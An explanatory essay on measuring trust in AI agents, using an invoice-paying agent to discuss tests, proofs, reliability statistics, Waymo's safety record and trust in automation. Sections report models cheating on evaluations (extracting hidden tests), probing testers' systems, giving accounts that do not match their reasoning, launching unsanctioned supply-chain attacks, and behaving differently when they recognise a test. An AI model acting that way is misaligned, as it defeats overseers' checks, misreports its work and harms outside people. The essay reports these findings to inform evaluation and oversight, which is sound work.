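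| Operating record: results from unsupervised service | Performance at real stakes | Rare failures have not happened yet, and nobody has noticed some of the others |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case the proof covers | The property is the wrong one, or the real system differs from the one in the proof |
| Inspection of internals: readings from inside the network | Signs of a likely failure that the agent does not report | Researchers misread the signal, or it means something else on other tasks |
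| The agent's statement of confidence | Which cases a person should check first | The agent is as confident in its bad work as in its good work |

Supervised work seems the safest choice, but it takes a lot of the supervisor's time. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) cites studies in which doctors still had to spend considerable time checking well-written AI reports because the doctors remained accountable for them. If a clerk supervising an agent stops checking its invoices properly to save time, her approvals become weak evidence of what the agent can do.

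Zabolotnii and colleagues want medical AI to meet the standards for measuring instruments. An instrument is calibrated before it is used in a clinic, and it comes with a range outside which its readings are unreliable. A test result for the invoice agent could come with a similar range, such as invoices in English, from existing suppliers, for under 10,000 pounds. They also warn that a system with acceptable average quality can still be dangerous if its worst errors fall on the riskiest cases. For example, an agent that gets 99 per cent of payments right may be making all its mistakes on the largest ones.

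### What can anyone prove?

Abbass and colleagues asked for verifiable assessments, which would rely on proof. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, while a test covers only a sample of cases.

For very simple learners, an engineer can describe every mistake the learner will make without running it. One of the small networks in their scheme had to learn the rule 3 × time + 5 × distance ≥ 150. Suppose it learned 3.1 × time + 5 × distance ≥ 150 instead. For non-negative inputs, the two rules disagree only in a thin strip between two lines. The strip is widest at distance 0, where it runs from a time of 48.4 to a time of 50, and it narrows to nothing at distance 30.

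The same approach fails for a language-model agent's judgements about invoices. The network is far larger and its inputs are arbitrary text. More fundamentally, nobody has a formula for whether an invoice is genuine. That depends on whether somebody delivered the goods, which a proof about the agent's software can't establish.

Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around the agent. The firm could put a small program between the agent and the bank. The program would release a payment only if it is for 6,200 pounds or less, or if the manager has approved it with a key that the agent can't reach. An engineer could prove that this program never releases a larger payment without the manager's approval, whatever the agent tries, so the agent's propensities would not matter for this one rule.

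Even this proof has gaps. The agent could pay an 8,000-pound invoice in two halves, each within the limit, so the engineer should have written the rule about the total owed to a supplier. The installed system may also differ from the one in the proof. A proof about the network that AISI designed for Zero Energy would have missed the problem with the router, which did not behave as designed. Abbass and colleagues' demand is therefore realistic for some fixed limits on an agent's conduct, but not for its competence in messy cases or its honesty.

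### Cheating in the exam

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task Sol planted code in a trial submission to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

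Sol's time horizon depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. They differ so much because each treats cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester drops the four tasks. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that took a shortcut through work it could have done. Dropping the tasks treats them as no harder than the others, although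 a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck. With Sol, dropping them also left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks.

The usual method is right for the manager, because a payment the agent made by a forbidden route is a failure even if the supplier gets the money. But she would learn more from the cheating than from any of the three estimates, because an agent that looks for the answer key in an exam might also adjust the ledger to make the accounts balance.

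METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. A clean record is therefore hard to interpret, but testers can reduce the problem by planting known misconduct and counting how much of it their monitors catch. If the monitors catch nearly all of it, a clean record is stronger evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

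Like Sol, every model that AISI checked in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat in some of the hacking tests. The more capable models were no more prone to cheating overall. A configuration mistake had made one test impossible to solve, and the model taking it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems.

Asking the models afterwards did not reliably expose the cheating, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In separate tests, AISI gave models unfinished work whose history already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its account to the user in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

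### Errors in the marking

An honest agent can still get the wrong score on a test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies tests the model has not seen. Developers widely used it to compare models until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had helped create it, published an audit and stopped reporting scores.

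OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 per cent had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned. An invoice exam would have the same fault if it failed an agent for writing "Limited" where the answer key had "Ltd". In another 18.8 per cent of the problems, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

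The 59.4 per cent error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, which were ones that o3 kept failing. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16.4 per cent of the full set of 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 six months earlier, so progress may have slowed largely because few fair problems were left to solve.

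Some of the passes were doubtful too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about 6 percentage points. One required an "edit_only" setting that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. A model could therefore pass from memory, or fail because the tests rejected correct work.

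OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorisation. According to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, OpenAI has since found serious faults in about 30 per cent of that set's 731 public tasks. Careful people made both sets, so a buyer should expect errors in any large automatic exam and ask whether anyone has checked a sample of the failures by hand.

### A test of conduct

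AISI also tests what models do when nobody has asked them to misbehave. During one of its routine hacking tests in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) then built simulations to test how readily OpenAI's models would act similarly. Other language models simulated the computers and people the agent dealt with, so nobody was harmed.

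In each simulation, the agent had to break into a target, and its instructions listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In a typical bad run, GPT-6 Astra noticed that the target used a piece of open-source software and decided to attack through it. It created a false identity, wrote malicious code and asked the volunteer who maintained the software to accept it, sometimes after sending harmless contributions to win the volunteer's trust.

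Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. These figures count only the most severe stage. Other runs ended after the model had already gone out of bounds, often while it was having trouble opening a false account. The test therefore partly measured ability. A model that can't get past the checks on new accounts will never deliver the code, even if it would otherwise try to, so some of the gap between Astra and Sol may reflect skill or persistence.

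AISI wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block it, so the 29 per cent is not a forecast of Astra's conduct at work. The comparison between models is more informative, but it applies only to this kind of situation. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, OpenAI found that monitors flagged Astra for serious misconduct about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely to make unauthorised transactions in realistic office settings, which is closer to what the manager cares about. Both sets of results can be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hard problem and could get past it by doing something forbidden. The manager would need to know how often her agent gets stuck.

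Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had drawn the most misconduct from it in early testing. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it tried in 4 of 49 runs. Much of the misconduct therefore depended on a loophole in the instructions, but Astra still tried in about 8 per cent of runs with the loophole explicitly closed.

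Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs on these scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The manager would want the agent to ask, but each time Astra received the same automatic reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." In 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. If the firm's email system sends out-of-office messages, the invoice agent's tests should include a few of them.

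### Does the agent know that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Suppose an agent recognises a share a of the tests. Let r be its rate of misconduct in the tests it recognises and u its rate in the others. The tester measures

m = a·r + (1 − a)·u,

but the manager wants to know u. If the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then r is 0 and u = m/(1 − a). A measured rate of 1 per cent would mean a true rate of 5 per cent if the agent recognised 80 per cent of the tests.

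Recognising a simulation can also make an agent look worse. Astra often pointed out errors in AISI's simulations, and sometimes justified an attack by saying that its target wasn't real. If it had recognised 20 per cent of the runs as simulations and attacked in all of those, its overall attack rate of 29 per cent would still imply attacks in about 11 per cent of the rest. If it had recognised 29 per cent or more, the figures alone would be consistent with no attacks in the rest. Souly and colleagues think recognition may have caused some of the attacks, but can't say how much of the difference between models it explains.

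But they give good reasons not to dismiss the result. Within a single run, Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked targets it had called likely to be real. It also found errors that did not exist, claiming, for example, that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and so must be fake. An agent that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is real is dangerous at work if it can mistake a real supplier for a simulated one.

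The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. The researchers in the Astra study gave the model that ran the simulation some tools to help with details it kept getting wrong, and told it to go back and correct a response when Astra noticed a mistake. Astra reasons in a different style from older models, so the researchers' earlier methods had sometimes missed its remarks about the simulation, and they began to check its messages one at a time.

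Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, designed their test setting more carefully. They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and confirmed no cases of sabotage. According to AISI, none of the models could reliably distinguish records of this set-up from records of real use. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 also mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell test scenarios from real use when asked. Counting a model's remarks about tests therefore gives only a lower limit on *a*.

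Hiding a test from an agent that can explore its surroundings is even harder. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the people running it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A firm can test the agent during real work, which a laboratory usually cannot. The manager can slip an occasional forged invoice into the ordinary post and have the bank hold any payment to the false account. The agent could not then recognise the test from its surroundings, which are real, though it might still notice the forgery. This works for small frauds that the manager can reverse. For accidents too harmful to stage, testers have to rely on simulations and on limits that hold whatever the agent believes.

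### Can an agent predict its own failures?

An agent that can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong is much easier to delegate to. Suppose the invoice agent would make 50 mistakes in 1,000 large invoices, and the manager's limit is one in a hundred. If it refers 100 invoices to her, including 45 of those it would get wrong, it makes only 5 mistakes on the other 900, or about 0.6 per cent. If it picks the 100 at random, it still makes mistakes on about 5 per cent of the rest, which is above her limit.

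*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models estimate their own chance of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote a solution, and another copy estimated the chance of success either before the work started or after reading the result. All three models tested were far too confident.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
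|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reading the finished work seemed to make the models slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures, perhaps because plausible solutions raised their estimates even when the solutions were wrong. With 100 tasks, though, the differences could be due to chance.

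The faults that NeuronFeed reports in SWE-bench Pro can't fully explain the overconfidence. Even if correct solutions to 30 per cent of these tasks had been rejected, the success rates would rise only to 65, 52 and 57 per cent, all below the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barkan and others that also found systematic overconfidence on coding tasks. Newer models may be less overconfident, but a manager should not assume so.

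Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct. If an agent always says 73 per cent and succeeds 35 per cent of the time, the manager can read 73 as 35. But she still wouldn't know which invoices to check. That requires discrimination, which means the agent is more confident when it will succeed than when it will fail. The models did become less confident partway through their work, but their confidence fell about as much before successes as before failures.

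A second opinion from another company's model helped little. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were correct. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging whether the work was correct helped more. The share of failed tasks given an estimated chance of success of 70 per cent or higher fell from 72 to 45 per cent. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the change only lowered every estimate by about the same amount. Claude and Gemini seemed to get better at identifying the failures, but the difference could be due to chance.

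Training can improve on this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome of the task. In a text-based simulated household, the confidence the agent stated early in a task became useful for deciding whether to hand that task to someone else, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It got better at recognizing hard tasks, but not at noticing when an attempt was going wrong. An invoice agent with this skill might learn to refer handwritten invoices to someone else, but it would not notice that it had just misread a total. The experiments used small models, and a test on simulated online shopping was inconclusive because the agents seldom succeeded.

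Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, instead predicted success from readings taken inside three small models while they worked on programming and database tasks. The readings predicted success better than methods based on the models' visible output, and taking them did not require changing the prompt or running a task several times. A firm that rents its invoice agent over the internet usually can't see inside it, so the developer would have to take the readings and pass on a score with each payment.

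## How much experience of a task is enough?

An agent can get experience of a task in training or in trials. In training, a developer shows the agent examples, such as invoices, scores its answers and adjusts it until they improve. In a trial, the agent stays the same and an observer learns about it. An agent trained on a million invoices may be excellent, but the number of invoices is weak evidence of its error rate, because the developer adjusted the agent to fit them. To estimate the error rate, somebody has to give the finished agent new invoices and count its mistakes.

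People usually learn a task while being judged on it. A new clerk, for example, learns from the same invoices her manager uses to judge her. Developers can separate learning from judging by freezing the agent so that it doesn't learn during a trial. If they then use a mistake from the trial to correct the agent, they have made a different agent, and the manager can't simply add its results to the earlier ones.

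### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has the same chance p of a mistake on every invoice, and a mistake on one invoice makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of n invoices in a row without a mistake is then (1 − p)^n. An agent that gets one invoice in a hundred wrong has a 37 per cent chance of handling a hundred without a mistake, so a clean record of that length doesn't rule such an agent out. By convention, statisticians ask for a record so long that an agent at the limit would achieve it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

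(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which rearranges to n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.1, so the manager needs 299 error-free payments before she can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, she needs 2,995.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, n clean trials put the error rate below about 3/n. Twenty clean payments therefore rule out only error rates above about 15 per cent.

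| Error rate to rule out | Payments needed if none goes wrong | Payments needed if one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The manager wanted fewer than one mistake in ten on small invoices and fewer than one in a hundred on large ones. She could check the first standard within days. But if the firm receives 25 large invoices a month, checking the second takes a year, and checking a standard of one in a thousand would take ten years.

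Ninety-five per cent confidence means that an agent with an error rate at or above the limit would have made at least one mistake in the test at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the agent is good enough. The test also often fails good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the manager's limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of making 299 payments without a mistake. To pass about three times in four, it would need an error rate near 0.1 per cent.

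### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure (3 divided by 1.09, times 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

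That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If the cars are only somewhat safer than human drivers, some deaths will occur, and testers will need far more driving to tell the two death rates apart. The last column of the table assumes that the car is 20 per cent safer and that the testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
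|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Common events are much easier to measure than rare ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would need only about a million miles. He pointed out that seat belts and air bags will still protect people when the car drives itself. His suggestion works if driverless crashes are about as deadly as crashes with human drivers, which nobody could know in advance.

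Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has a long enough record to test some of this. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records of human crashes in the same counties, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the human crash rates of the districts where its cars drive most. It counts all crashes, whoever was at fault, and injuries to anyone inside or outside the car.

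| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts, which treats the human rate as exact. This assumption is reasonable because the human figures cover billions of miles and most of the uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller mileage.

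The evidence on injuries is strong. Chance can't plausibly explain 183 crashes where 1,024 would be normal, so any remaining doubt is about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo's cars with recent models and found 90 per cent fewer injury claims, though Waymo describes the study as still under peer review. Waymo's staff can also advise a car remotely in confusing situations, so the record reflects both the software and its human helpers.

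Waymo compiled these figures about its own product. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, but the latest covers 56.7 million miles, so reviewers have not checked most of the mileage. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* also analyses reported crashes. The institute's researchers decided for themselves which crashes were serious enough for a police report and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. They could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available.

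The reduction in crashes varies widely between tasks. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. About one in 60 of Waymo's injury crashes was serious or fatal, compared with about one in 18 for human drivers. The ratio that Bishop's suggestion relies on has therefore changed, so far in the cars' favour, although Waymo's figure is based on only three serious crashes. Waymo leaves out possible serious crashes for which it could not get a police report, and counting two more would lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95 to 91 per cent.

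Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's figures cover city streets without appreciable snow. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Waymo has also rebuilt past fatal crashes in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulation itself and chose the town where the crashes had happened.

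### Why testing runs out

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in an airliner's critical systems to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that testing could not show that complex software met such a target.

They started with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

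t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. After a month without failure, the manager can therefore expect about even odds of another. An engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure must first see it run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early and get fixed, while those that remain cause failures ever more rarely. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

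The lowest failure rate that anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected some readers' interpretation of the argument as meaning that no one could ever claim a rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000. Cheap computing has moved the limit, since engineers can now run enormous numbers of simulated trials. But they then have to establish whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. If an invoice agent processed a million invented invoices overnight, the manager would still have to ask who invented them and whether they resembled real ones.

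Another option is to require less reliability from the agent. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. The manager does the same when she puts a fixed payment limit between the agent and the bank. She then needs only enough evidence to justify risking losses up to that limit.

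### Evidence from before the trials

Examiners license new drivers after one short test, which can't by itself show that a driver will rarely crash. The test is informative because millions of people have passed similar ones, and their later records show how often such drivers crash. Similar records from other agents can reduce the number of trials a new agent needs before people can trust it.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show by how much. An assessor states a prior confidence θ that the agent's failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. She makes no other claim about the rate, and the method assumes the least favourable possibility that fits what she has stated. After n clean trials, her confidence that the failure rate is at most p is at least

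θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The first term is for an agent that meets the target, and the second is for one that is only just unacceptable. Each trial without a failure shrinks the second term faster than the first. For cars, Zhao and colleagues set ε at a hundredth of the death rate for human driving. With 90 per cent prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death would be enough, instead of 275 million, but with 10 per cent it would take 476 million.

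The formula gives similar results for the manager's large invoices if p is 1 per cent and ε is 0.1 per cent. She needs 83 error-free payments if she starts 90 per cent confident that the agent meets the target, 326 if she starts at 50 per cent, and 569 if she starts at 10 per cent. If she starts with doubts, she can therefore need more trials than the simple formula requires. Failures also sharply increase the amount of experience the method requires. In an example with 43 deaths, it required about sixteen times as many miles as RAND's method did.

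The conclusion then depends on whether the 90 per cent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety systems simple enough to verify, such as a monitor that stops the car, and on the service record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of arguments from a good development process. If a method has produced ten successes out of ten and nobody had an opinion beforehand, the chance of an eleventh is 11/12, by the same formula used to rate suppliers on their kept promises. That leaves a one in twelve chance of failure, which is a poor basis for claiming extreme reliability. Each generation of language models also differs from the last in ways that its developers don't fully understand, so calling them "similar systems" overstates how alike they are.

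### Trials that resemble one another

All of these calculations treat trials as independent. Suppose the agent's 299 clean payments went to only 30 suppliers, each of which sends the same form every time. If the agent handles every later invoice from a supplier exactly as it handled the first, the manager has seen only about 30 independent trials, which rule out only error rates above about 10 per cent.

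Failures can also come in runs. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) handle this by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure is followed by another. The assessor can then check how much a claim depends on assuming that trials are independent. A simpler precaution is to spread the trials over many suppliers, formats and months.

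Even a careful count of errors may leave out the kind of error, which the manager needs to know. An agent can pay a forged invoice or refuse a genuine one, and a log that records only "four errors in 50,000" does not distinguish them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied the same problem in records from a car's safety monitor, which may brake needlessly or fail to brake. They found that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

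They recommend logging every decision with the software version, the inputs and the conditions, and working out afterwards what the right decision was. The right decision is harder to work out when the agent intervenes. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been pointless, and someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Likewise, a firm never learns how many refused invoices were genuine unless a clerk follows them up.

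### New conditions

An agent's record reflects the conditions in which it was earned. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles. Much of the difference between the cities arises because the human crash rate on the streets where Waymo drives is more than twice as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. But Waymo's cars also crashed somewhat more often per mile in Los Angeles.

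The simplest fix is to keep a separate count for each kind of work. If 30 of the agent's 1,000 error-free payments were in foreign currencies, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of 0.3 per cent for all payments but 10 per cent for those in foreign currencies. Separate counts avoid overstating the agent's experience of a task, but they build up slowly because each starts from zero.

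Zhao and colleagues offer a way to reuse part of the old record. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for the claim in their first example, and the company wants to make the same claim about a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs no further miles. If she is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more. If she is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as in the first city.

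The assessor's weaker starting belief about the second city explains the last figure, which looks absurd because the company could seemingly do better by throwing the first record away. She started with 90 per cent confidence in the car's design for the first city, but for the second she replaced this with the belief that the car will probably do no worse there than before. If the evidence about the design applies equally to both cities, she should say so and use it again.

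### Copies, checkers and opponents

Because software can be copied, a hundred copies of an agent can complete 299 trials in an afternoon, and each trial counts as evidence about all of them. But the copies also share every fault. If a bank changes the layout of its statements, all hundred will make the same mistake on the same morning, which a hundred clerks would rarely do. The average loss per invoice may therefore be small while the loss on one bad day is ruinous. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and others on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits early use of an agent and expands it as the record of safe operation grows, so that a shared fault does less damage before anyone finds it.

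Having a second agent check the first catches fewer mistakes if both tend to fail on the same hard cases. Suppose each agent misses one forgery in a hundred. If their misses are independent, both miss the same forgery once in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of the forgeries are hard, and each agent independently misses a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each still misses one in a hundred overall, but both miss the same one once in 1,000, ten times as often. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found this pattern in programs written by separate teams. Using different versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. To learn how often two agents fail together, a manager has to test them as a pair, which takes as many trials as testing a single agent as reliable as the pair.

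Opponents cause a worse problem, because an error rate describes invoices as they happen to arrive, and a forger chooses which ones to send. An agent that goes wrong on one layout in 10,000 will have an excellent record with honest suppliers. But a forger who can buy access to the same agent can try thousands of layouts in private, find one that the agent gets wrong and send only that, so the error rate on the forger's invoices will be close to 100 per cent.

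Test engineers can steer trials towards rare, dangerous situations and then correct for how seldom those situations occur. The correction doesn't work here, because the forger decides how often they occur. Testers can instead hire people to attack the agent and report how often the attacks succeed by number of attempts, as the comparison of prompt injection did. That measures resistance only to the attacks those people thought of, and someone may invent a new one. The proven payment limit holds against both known and new attacks, so for fraud it deserves more of the manager's confidence than a clean record of any length.

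### Does a record survive an update?

After an update, an agent's earlier record is the record of a different agent. Most updates are improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount. They cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It says that dividing them would leave too few for a reliable comparison, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it. Combining them is a fair way to judge whether the service has reduced injuries, but a passenger can't learn from the result how safe this week's version is. At an earlier total of about 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92, 83 and 82 per cent for the same three outcomes, so the updates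 since then can't have done much harm on average.

Injury crashes could also reveal a bad release fairly quickly. At 4 million miles a week and its present rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. A release that doubled the rate would lead to about 21, enough to stand out. Detecting a rise in deaths might take years with the same fleet.

Few firms have that much traffic, so the manager has to decide how much of the old record to keep. The method that Zhao and colleagues used for a second city also works for a new version of an agent. Suppose the manager started with 90 per cent confidence in the agent's design, the agent made the 83 clean payments she needed, and the developer then updated it. If she is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, she needs 24 more clean payments to restore her claim. If she is 80 per cent sure, she needs 218.

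An estimate of 99 per cent is hard to justify for a language model, because fine-tuning on one task can change its behaviour in others, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. The manager can improve her estimate by running the new version on last year's invoices, with payments switched off, and checking every case where its output differs from the old version's. This would catch many accidental changes, but the test is weaker evidence if the developer trained the new version on those invoices.

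Some agents keep learning from the firm's own work, so they change slightly every day. The manager can then log the agent's version with each payment and have the developer freeze the agent between reviews, though freezing it means known faults will stay in place a little longer.

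## How does people's trust change as they work with a machine?

Few managers keep the careful counts that these calculations need. Most rely on an impression of the agent, which they start forming before they use it and revise as they notice what it does. Experiments have found that such impressions can lead people to trust a machine too little or too much. People may stop using a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even though it does the job better than they do. They may also stop checking its work after seeing it succeed hundreds of times.

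Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed 101 papers on trust in automation, divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which *Trust in automated vehicles* links to age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. In a self-driving car, for example, these can include the weather, whether the car is overtaking, and how confident the driver feels. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system. Marsh and Dibben had earlier proposed the same three layers.

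Hoff and Bashir also split learned trust in two. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that initial learned trust is what a person has before using a system, and dynamic learned trust forms during use. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* points out that people have only indirect information at the initial stage, so the manager's initial trust in the invoice agent might come from a colleague's recommendation or the seller's brochure. Her dynamic trust comes from watching the agent pay her firm's invoices.

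Dynamic trust is the only one of these that draws on what this agent has done for this firm. A manager who likes new technology and has heard a persuasive sales pitch may trust the agent a great deal before it has made any payments. Her trust can then change quickly with experience. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured people's trust repeatedly during a single automated drive in a simulator and found that it rose.

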